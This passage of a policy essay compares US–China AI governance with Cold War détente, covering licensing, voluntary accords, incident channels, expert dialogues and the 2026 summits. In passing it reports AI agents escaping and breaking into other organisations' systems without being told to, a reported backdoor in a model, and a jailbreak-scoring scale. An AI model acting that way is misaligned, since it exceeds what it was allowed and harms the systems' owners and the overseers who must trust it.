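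Other companies took notice of the order. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and by 8 July it had approval for a broad release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls this licensing without a law behind it. The think tank is critical of Trump, but the sequence of events supports its description.

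The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in August but has not published it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, is suing for information about it. Reed Albergotti suggests in Semafor that there may not be much to hide yet, because officials are still working out how to evaluate the models. Either way, unpublished rules won't convince Beijing that American companies are under control.

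A ban on publishing dangerous models would be central to any bargain on open weights, but it could violate the US Constitution. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as protected speech. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. An American president might therefore sign such a bargain and then have the courts strike down the ban.

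### The accord and the bills

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent outside auditor to check them, and have a board committee review the auditor's reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced any means of enforcement.

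The accord could make companies more careful, but as announced it does little to support an agreement with China. The auditors report to the company's own board, so the government would not necessarily learn of an incident any sooner. The text leaves open whether the steps could later become law.

Congress has several bills to choose from. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* reports that the draft would require audits and security testing of frontier models. The AI Incident Reporting Act would make the Commerce Department tell congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident. Trahan's later FRONTIER Act would create a regulator in that department and let the government block dangerous models.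 None had become law by early December.

### What Beijing can order

The James Madison Institute, an American think tank that opposes AI licensing, writes that the Chinese government holds "veto power" over the AI products its citizens can use. This is broadly right for public chatbots. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service able to influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. In practice, registration works as a permit. The regulator had registered about 300 services by the end of 2024.

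The Chinese government has other means of control. A 2017 law requires companies to assist state intelligence work. Export rules cover some algorithms, and state funds hold small stakes with special rights in units of ByteDance and Alibaba. Officials can also pressure executives without citing any law. A Chinese company would find it much harder than Anthropic to publish a protest on the evening it received an order.

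But these powers don't cover everything an AI agreement would need. The 2023 rules exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. That leaves out training, internal testing and services sold only abroad, where an incident like the Hugging Face one would begin. The assessments have also focused mainly on forbidden content, so a model could pass them and still be dangerous in a cyberattack.

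China is ahead of the United States on reporting. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report major cyber incidents within an hour, and most other network operators within four. But the rules mainly cover organisations whose own systems are harmed. Beijing would probably learn quickly of an attack on a Chinese hospital, but it is less clear that a developer would have to report that its agent had attacked a hospital abroad.

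Companies have also misjudged how far they could go. In June 2021 the ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York, although Chinese regulators had reportedly urged it to wait. Within days the regulators began an investigation and ordered app stores in China to remove its app, and a year later they fined it about $1.2 billion. The state won, as it usually does, but only after Didi had done what officials wanted to prevent. Punishing a company after it had published a model's weights would be too late to undo the release.

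Beijing also depends on its developers for knowledge. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where companies, universities and safety researchers understand the risks of frontier AI but governments have the authority to act in a crisis. State-backed institutions such as the Shanghai AI Lab narrow the gap in China, but they do not automatically know what is happening inside Moonshot or DeepSeek.

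Beijing can probably compel its developers more easily than Washington can, but it would have more difficulty proving that it had done so. American companies publish the orders they receive, journalists question them, and opponents sue. A foreign government has far less evidence of whether a Chinese company has obeyed a private instruction.

### Could companies deal with each other directly?

If governments can't speak reliably for their companies, the companies could try to reassure each other, and outside evaluators are one way to start. Anthropic has already given a foreign government access to a frontier model, letting Britain's AI Security Institute test Fable 5's safeguards before release. Under the June order, however, a Chinese evaluator could not even have used the model. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that nobody outside knows whether the secret framework prevents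 companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A Chinese developer would also remember that METR, despite unusually good access to Anthropic, could not publish much of its evidence.

Sharing incident reports looks more practical. IAPS's *Scaling Securely* describes a process for deciding who should hear first when someone discovers that a model has a dangerous ability. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a common scale for jailbreaks, the techniques that get round a model's safeguards. It would score each one on four points:

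- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much skill and effort an attack still requires
- how easily others could discover it

No Chinese company is among the named partners, and the scale does not cover agents that escape by themselves. But a similar scale could help define an "incident", which the September agreement does not do. For example, companies in both countries could report anything above a certain score.

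Xiao describes one case of cross-border help, in which an open-source model from the Chinese developer Z.ai helped contain the agent in the Hugging Face incident. Nobody needed to negotiate for this help, because Z.ai had already published the model.

Companies face legal as much as political obstacles to frank reporting. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over Hugging Face, so a company's lawyers have good reason to advise it to say little. Congress could protect companies that report promptly, as aviation rules partly protect pilots, though victims would object if this kept them from being compensated.

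Outsiders can easily check an announced delay to a product's release. In June, OpenAI's rivals could see that most customers could not use GPT-5.6, but not whether OpenAI was using it internally. A promise to delay training is even harder to check, because outsiders would see only that no new model had appeared, which happens for many commercial reasons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for slower development, but American companies that agreed to hold back could face an antitrust case. Companies also cannot make promises on behalf of their country's army.

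### What unofficial experts have changed

During the Cold War, people outside government sometimes made progress when officials could not. The best-known forum, the Pugwash conferences, began in July 1957, when 22 scientists from both sides met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. Several participants had influence at home. Jerome Wiesner attended the Moscow conference in late 1960, a few weeks before he became Kennedy's science adviser, and the leading Soviet members belonged to the Academy of Sciences, which advised the Kremlin.

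Pugwash influenced the test ban talks. In September 1962 its American and Soviet participants proposed sealed automatic instruments that would detect underground nuclear tests. That December Khrushchev offered to accept three of them on Soviet territory. The idea failed because the two governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow in addition to the instruments, and the 1963 treaty left out underground tests.

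The Pugwash conferences plausibly influenced the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, but their effect is harder to isolate. American scientists argued there from 1964 that such defences would drive an arms race, and some Soviet participants who first disagreed later came to agree. But McNamara made the same argument to Kosygin officially in 1967.

The Dartmouth Conferences, which began at Dartmouth College in 1960, brought together writers, business people and former officials. They produced less on weapons, but their founder, the magazine editor Norman Cousins, became a useful messenger. In April 1963 Khrushchev told him that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three inspections a year because he believed the Americans would agree to three, but Washington then asked for eight. Cousins relayed this complaint to Kennedy and urged him to make a conciliatory gesture. Kennedy gave a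 speech on peace in June, and the test ban followed in August. Cousins was one influence among many, but he explained a misunderstanding that official negotiators had not cleared up.

Current dialogues between American and Chinese experts have produced fewer known results so far. Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, who include leading scientists from China and the West, agreed in Beijing in March 2024 that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, but neither government has adopted this as a rule. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue was five years old when Biden and Xi agreed on human control of nuclear weapons. Its members may have helped make that agreement possible, but no public record shows that either leader took the idea from them. The comparison may be unfair to the newer dialogues, because much of Pugwash's influence became clear only when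 archives opened decades later.

They have a weakness that Pugwash had to a lesser degree. Physicists who advised their governments could influence weapons the governments owned, but an AI scientist has to convince a company as well as a ministry, and many of the people who know most about the newest models work under confidentiality agreements. Xiao adds that researchers from the two countries have fewer and fewer chances to meet, and that some need assurance that taking part won't affect their future travel. Xiao proposed joint exercises on system failures and misread signals, and talks on terminology, in an earlier essay, *Beyond the AI Race*.

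In a more ambitious private experiment, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1986 to monitor nuclear testing. By July American scientists were running seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, although the Reagan administration had refused to join the Soviet moratorium on tests. The scientists needed Moscow's permission, and Gorbachev wanted the publicity. Still, they showed that foreign monitoring on Soviet soil was possible. Moscow accepted inspections shortly afterwards, at the Stockholm conference.

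An American nonprofit and a Chinese university could try the same with AI verification. Each would set aside a few hundred older chips, run both declared and hidden training jobs, and invite the other to find the hidden ones with power meters and network traffic monitors. Neither would have to expose a commercial model, and both governments would learn whether the equipment works. The two institutions would need export licences for some of the instruments and visas for the engineers.

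## Do the political conditions that sustained détente exist today?

Joint experiments, hotlines and treaties need two governments that are willing to deal with each other. Historians usually explain that willingness in the early 1970s by five conditions: the scare of the Cuban missile crisis, rough equality in nuclear weapons, a settled dividing line in Europe, economic motives, and leaders who wanted to bargain. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) describes a "fragile US-China detente", but only the last of these conditions is clearly present today.

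### Would an AI crisis have to come first?

After the Cuban missile crisis, the superpowers took much longer to agree on measures that required major sacrifices than on those that required little. They signed the hotline memorandum eight months after the crisis and the test ban less than ten months after it, but took nine and a half years to sign SALT I. The crisis also gave Moscow a reason to build up its arsenal. A Soviet deputy foreign minister reportedly told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to them again, and the Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade building missiles.

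ChinaFile argues that the Cuban Missile Crisis was neither the only nor the most important cause of détente, and that a future thaw does not require a crisis. Daly and Litwak (2024) are less sure. In *How to manage and de-risk an emerging Cold War II with China*, they urge the two governments to start talking now, but leave open whether the two can find common cause "without a new Cuban Missile Crisis".

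AI has already caused incidents, though none has frightened both Trump and Xi. By late September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each reported that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems without being told to. In a poll that month, 73 per cent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. But Trump has called the idea that AI threatens humanity a "hoax", according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) judged global cooperation unlikely before a major incident.

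A major incident might not bring the United States and China together either. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev both feared nuclear war, knew who had caused the crisis and could each decide to end it. If an American AI agent brought down a Chinese bank, Beijing would have someone to blame and might retaliate instead of proposing rules. Incidents worsened relations more than once in the Cold War. The Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane in May 1960, and the quarrel wrecked a summit in Paris two weeks later. A crisis is most likely to bring rivals together when neither can blame the other, such as after a terrorist attack using an AI model that anyone can download.

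Washington and Beijing agreed on the AI incident channel without a shock like the Cuban missile crisis, so more modest measures evidently do not require one. The years that passed between that crisis and SALT suggest that a crisis alone would not be enough to produce limits on AI itself.

### The argument from asymmetry

Susan Thornton, who headed East Asian policy at the US State Department until 2018, explained in a Stimson Center article why Beijing was reluctant to accept American-style guardrails. She wrote it while Lloyd Austin was defense secretary, and it covered military accidents and nuclear weapons, not AI.

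She argued that the American and Soviet governments made their agreements while relations were improving. Their arsenals were roughly equal, their forces worked in similar ways, and their ships and aircraft met all over the world. American and Chinese arsenals are far from equal. (The Pentagon put China's at a little over 600 warheads in 2024, when the United States had about 3,700.) Most dangerous encounters between American and Chinese forces happen close to China, so rules for them would mainly protect American operations there. Washington and Moscow also wanted to spend less on weapons. Beijing doesn't think it is in an arms race, and it regards heavy American military spending as a mistake it has no duty to correct.

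Her last point is that China relies on keeping the United States unsure of what Chinese forces can do and how they would respond, above all over Taiwan. Chinese officials worry that if Washington knew more, it would take bigger risks. Daly and Litwak add that China studied the arms talks of the 1970s but took no part in them, so its officials never went through the long argument in which the two superpowers came to accept that each could destroy the other. In 2024 Beijing still said there was no parity to justify a strategic dialogue.

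Much of this applies less well to AI. American developers lead Chinese ones by months, while the American nuclear stockpile is about six times as large as China's. Companies in both countries build similar models by similar methods and have customers around the world, so an accident could begin on either side and do damage almost anywhere. Relations have also improved since Thornton wrote. ChinaFile adds that, even on nuclear weapons, Beijing may become more willing to talk as its arsenal grows, so inequality may delay arms control without ruling it out. Thornton herself suggested starting with new technologies, and noted that the Obama administration had held talks with China on cyber warfare and sparing critical infrastructure.

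Her point about secrecy does apply to AI. China would have good reason to hide how many chips its army uses, especially if the number were low. A warning that an AI agent has escaped reveals much less, so her objection is strong against verifying limits but weak against a channel for reporting incidents.

### Why would a country that expects to win accept limits?

Trump has repeatedly spoken against international cooperation on AI. On 22 September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Two days after his Washington meeting with Xi, he said that China wanted to "stop our progress", and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump says he does not want to 'integrate' with China on AI* (2026)). On 29 September he said that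 governing AI together with Xi would make it harder for American companies to stay ahead.

His suspicion has some basis. A country that is behind has an interest in rules that slow the leader, while the leader prefers rules that preserve its lead. In 1964, the United States proposed a missile freeze while it was ahead, and the Soviet Union rejected it.

Suppose, for illustration, that American officials see an 80 per cent chance of keeping the lead and a 4 per cent chance that the race ends in a disaster for both countries. Suppose too that a strict limit would cut the risk of disaster to 2 per cent but also cut the chance of keeping the lead to 70 per cent. Washington would be giving up ten percentage points on the lead to gain two on avoiding disaster, so the limit would be worth having only if the disaster were more than five times as bad as losing the lead. An incident channel that lowers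 the risk even slightly, without affecting the chance of keeping the lead, is worth having on almost any figures.

An official who thinks an AI disaster is very unlikely would reject a limit on AI however bad the disaster would be. Trump seems close to this position. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) quotes him saying that people who warn about AI are "bringing up things that won't happen". If this is his view, convincing him that a lead over China won't last would not change his estimate of the risk.

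Countries that led in a technology have accepted limits on it before. In 1963 the United States had learned more from nuclear tests than the Soviet Union had, and Kennedy's officials told senators that a ban on tests above ground would help preserve the American lead. The United States also had better missile-defence technology when it signed the 1972 treaty limiting such defences, but a plan to build them had survived in the Senate in August 1969 only on the vice president's casting vote. Nixon could not be sure that Congress would keep funding them, so he gave up defences he might have lost anyway and got Soviet limits in return.

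American AI policy could reach a similar point. In the poll that KSL cites, 55 per cent of Americans thought it would be good to slow AI development, and Trump's party lost the midterm elections in November. If Congress is going to restrict American developers anyway, a president who wants to stay ahead has a reason to ask Beijing for matching restrictions. Until such restrictions look likely, Trump will want to keep most of what he could trade away. Nixon likewise wanted to keep MIRVs, and did, but the Soviet Union caught up within a few years.

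### Taiwan, trade and two leaders

Détente in Europe depended on a dividing line that both sides had stopped trying to move. In 1970 West Germany signed treaties with the Soviet Union and Poland that accepted the borders left by the Second World War. In 1971 the four powers that occupied Berlin agreed on access to the city, the most likely place for a war to start. The Helsinki Accords confirmed the borders in 1975.

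The United States and China have no such settlement over Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. The dispute also directly affects AI because TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips on the island. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the United States should "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan or risk setbacks, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). An AI agreement would therefore be vulnerable to a dispute unrelated to how models behave.

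The economic motive for limits has partly reversed. ChinaFile cites Brezhnev's complaint to Ford in 1974 that the billions going into nuclear arms would be better spent on citizens. Missiles earned nothing, so a ceiling on them saved money. But AI companies sell what they build, so a ceiling would lose them customers and slow growth in both countries.

Ordinary trade still gives the American and Chinese governments a reason to stay calm. It is far larger than American–Soviet trade ever was, and both countries were hurt when they fought over it in 2025. But it also gives each country something to withhold. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) describes how the dispute has moved from tariffs to export controls on American chips and Chinese rare earths.

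ChinaFile points out that détente began without a consensus in Washington, since senior officials in the State and Defense Departments and leading members of Congress opposed it. Some public support was enough if the president led. Trump and Xi clearly want to keep meeting. Trump said in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things." In China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero calls Trump "Xi's best option", because Beijing blames the latest chip curbs on divisions within the administration.

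A relationship that depends on two leaders is only as durable as their hold on power. Nixon resigned in August 1974, about two years after the Moscow summit, and Brezhnev's health began to fail that winter. Trump's term ends in January 2029.

### How détente came apart

The first serious break was over trade. In October 1972 the United States promised the Soviet Union normal tariffs, and Moscow agreed to repay part of its wartime debt. That August, the Soviet government had imposed a heavy exit tax on educated emigrants, which fell mainly on Jews. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik responded with an amendment that denied normal tariffs and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration. Kissinger obtained private assurances from Moscow, Jackson announced them as a victory, and the Soviet government denied having given them. Ford signed the amendment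 into law in January 1975, and Moscow cancelled the trade agreement the same month.

The amendment's supporters hoped it would increase Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union, but emigration at first fell, from about 35,000 people in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975. It rose to some 51,000 in 1979, when Moscow wanted the Senate to approve SALT II. Both Jackson's supporters, who favored pressure, and Kissinger's, who favored quiet bargaining, could read these figures as proof that their approach worked.

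The war in Angola did more damage to détente's reputation. Portugal gave up the colony in November 1975, and three armed movements fought to replace it. The Soviet Union and Cuba backed one, while the United States and South Africa helped the other two. By spring 1976 Cuba had about 36,000 troops there, armed with Soviet weapons, and the movement they backed had won. Many Americans saw this as a Soviet conquest by proxy, though Cuban records opened later indicate that Fidel Castro sent the first combat troops without asking Moscow. Ford, who was fighting Ronald Reagan for the Republican nomination, announced in March 1976 that he would stop using the word "détente".

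Critics also charged that Moscow was using the respite to arm. In 1976 a panel of outside analysts known as Team B told the CIA that it had underestimated Soviet ambitions. The agency also nearly doubled its estimate of the share of the Soviet economy that went to defence, because it had concluded that Soviet factories were less efficient than it had thought, so the same weapons cost more to make. In 1983 the CIA reported that Soviet weapons purchases had hardly grown since 1976.

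SALT II was in trouble before the invasion of Afghanistan. In the late summer of 1979, American officials announced that they had found a Soviet brigade in Cuba. It had been there since the 1960s, but the uproar delayed the Senate's work on the treaty for weeks. On 12 December NATO decided to put new American missiles in Western Europe in response to Soviet medium-range missiles. The same day, a small group of Soviet leaders approved sending troops into Afghanistan. With the treaty stalled and new missiles coming, they had little left to lose in their relations with the United States. In January Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote, cut grain sales to the Soviet Union and began organising a boycott of the Moscow Olympics.

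### What critics and defenders make of it

Critics such as Jackson and Reagan argued that détente was one-sided because Moscow gained trade, technology and respectability but kept arming and expanding while Americans relaxed. Kissinger, defending his policy, blamed its failure on Congress and the Watergate scandal that forced Nixon out. He argued that détente needed both rewards and penalties, and that Congress removed the reward with the Jackson–Vanik amendment and the penalty by cutting off covert aid to Angola.

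The critics were right about the new missiles and the interventions. But the United States added about as many warheads as the Soviet Union did in those years, so it does not seem to have relaxed. Kissinger's account explains why he had so little influence over Soviet policy by 1976, but it doesn't explain the invasion of Afghanistan very well. Soviet leaders sent troops there mainly because they feared losing a communist government on their own border.

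ChinaFile defends détente by pointing to its later effects. Dissidents in Eastern Europe could appeal to the human rights promises in the Helsinki Accords. Contact with the West also helped the careers of Soviet officials with new ideas, some of whom later advised Gorbachev. This argument is awkward to make to Beijing because, as ChinaFile concedes, détente's power to change the Soviet system could be the main reason for China's leaders to resist a détente of their own.

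### What outlasted the break

| Instrument | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Hotline | Kept; in 1984 the two governments agreed to add a fax link |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | Kept; the navies held their yearly review even in 1980 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Kept until the United States left in 2002 |
| SALT II | Never ratified, but both sides observed it until 1986 |
| Cooperation against the spread of nuclear weapons | Continued, with regular meetings of officials from late 1982 |
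| Trade agreement of 1972 | Cancelled by Moscow in January 1975 |
| Pledges of 1972 and 1973 | Still in force on paper, but useful mainly for accusations |
| Talks on anti-satellite weapons and on navies in the Indian Ocean | Stopped in 1978 and 1979 without an agreement |
| Scientific exchanges | Cut back; Washington let three agreements lapse in 1982 |

The instruments that lasted were mostly ones a government would have hurt itself by ending. Carter could punish Moscow by stopping grain shipments, though this also hurt American farmers. Cutting the hotline would have left him without it in the next crisis, and ending the naval rules would have exposed American sailors to more mock attacks. Trade and scientific exchanges looked like favours, so withdrawing them was a natural way to show anger. In 1982 the US National Academy of Sciences also left the joint research institute that Anthony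 De Luca-Baratta now proposes as a model for AI safety, though another American academy took its place.

SALT II's survival was surprising because the treaty limited weapons and had no legal force. Reagan had called it "fatally flawed" but kept to it as long as Moscow did. One reason was that the largest Soviet missiles could carry more warheads than the treaty allowed, so without it Moscow could have expanded its force faster than the United States. Each government could also see whether the other was complying. In 1985 the US Navy took the missile submarine *Sam Rayburn* out of service to stay under the ceiling. Reagan abandoned the limits the next year, when new US weapons were arriving and after he had long complained about Soviet violations.

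Arrangements also survived more easily when few people had to agree to them. Naval officers and hotline crews could continue their work without a Senate vote or a summit. But the trade agreement required Congress to change the tariff law, which gave Jackson a chance to intervene.

The Moscow–Washington hotline outlasted détente, but that doesn't prove it was useful, since a line that nobody needs is easy to keep. A crisis line with China may also be less durable. China declined the Pentagon's call during the 2023 balloon affair because it was angry, treating the line as a favour it could withdraw, much as Washington treated grain sales to the Soviet Union. An AI incident channel would last as the hotline did only if Chinese leaders came to think that refusing to talk would hurt China too.

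### Three summits and a chip rule

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. The first two meetings produced new bodies for trade and investment, a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods, better communication on AI risks, and an extension of the trade truce to 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). In Shenzhen, Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012.

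The United States tightened its chip controls in the same week. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced that companies would need licences to export advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Data centre operators would also need licences to offer large amounts of computing power to Chinese clients. AsiaOne reports that the rule took effect on the day the leaders met. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. China had suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and that suspension was due to expire later that month.

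Nixon's bombing of North Vietnam did not spoil the Moscow summit of 1972 either. But unlike Shenzhen, that summit ended with two signed arms agreements. AsiaOne reports that, apart from soybeans, China has made only a fraction of the farm purchases it promised, and that rare-earth shipments remain far below their level before the trade war. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, says that Beijing has learned to keep its promises "step by step". This resembles Kissinger's linkage with the roles reversed, since Beijing now withholds rewards until it sees how Washington behaves.

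Congress may again interfere with the bargaining. In the week of the summit, a US senator introduced a bill to revoke China's normal trade status. China was also subject to the Jackson–Vanik amendment and needed a yearly waiver until 2002. The new bill would be harsher than Jackson–Vanik, which denied Moscow a benefit it had never received, because Chinese exporters have had normal trade status for decades. China could also retaliate by restricting rare earth exports, and the Soviet Union had no equivalent option in 1975.

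### Talk without signing, or cooperate despite distrust?

The week before the May summit, *AI Dialogue with China* from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, advised Washington to talk to Beijing about AI but sign nothing. It cites two earlier treaties as warnings. Five powers limited their battleships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Japan withdrew in 1934 and built freely, and R Street argues that this left the others with navies designed around the treaty. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention but violated it. R Street thinks an AI agreement would be prone to both kinds of failure, because AI has no measurable equivalent of a ship's tonnage and it is hard to tell whether a research programme is complying.

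The biological example is strong, but the naval one is weaker than it looks. Japan gave two years' notice, and for much of the treaty's life Congress would not pay for enough ships to bring the US Navy up to the treaty's limits. R Street's advice also conflicts with its own favourite precedent, the Cold War hotline, which the United States and the Soviet Union set up by signing a memorandum. The important difference between documents is whether they limit what a country may build, which a signed list of reportable AI incidents would not do.

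Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, starts from the same distrust but wants more from the talks. In a September 2026 essay, Xiao sorts the possible topics into three groups. Xiao thinks misuse by criminals and terrorists offers the clearest chance of early cooperation, including agreed lists of infrastructure that nobody should attack. Malfunctions would need a technical group that meets regularly. Effects on society, such as harm to children and job losses, may be the least sensitive topic and so the easiest one on which to show goodwill. For emergencies, Xiao would begin with named contacts in the relevant agencies, an arrangement that could become more formal over time.

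Xiao criticises Washington for saying it wants to discuss shared risks while treating Chinese AI as a threat and adding sanctions. Xiao also criticises Beijing for requesting serious technical talks without saying publicly what it wants from them, which leaves the Americans to set most of the agenda. Distrust has spread even to safety work. After a Chinese government database reported a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, Alibaba banned its staff from using the model.

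R Street and Xiao both want regular contact and a way to handle crises, and neither proposes a cap on AI. But Xiao thinks contact needs a minimum of confidence to work, while R Street thinks rivals can talk without trust. Xiao therefore asks governments not to impose new technology restrictions just before a dialogue. The chip rule of 16 November was such a restriction, and Xi still met Trump, which mildly supports R Street's view. The meeting is weaker evidence about talks between engineers, because those who fear losing their visas have less reason to attend than leaders who enjoy summits.

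If the truce lapses on 10 January and the two countries return to a trade war, that will be an early test of whether their duty officers keep answering each other about AI incidents, as American and Soviet crews did after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.
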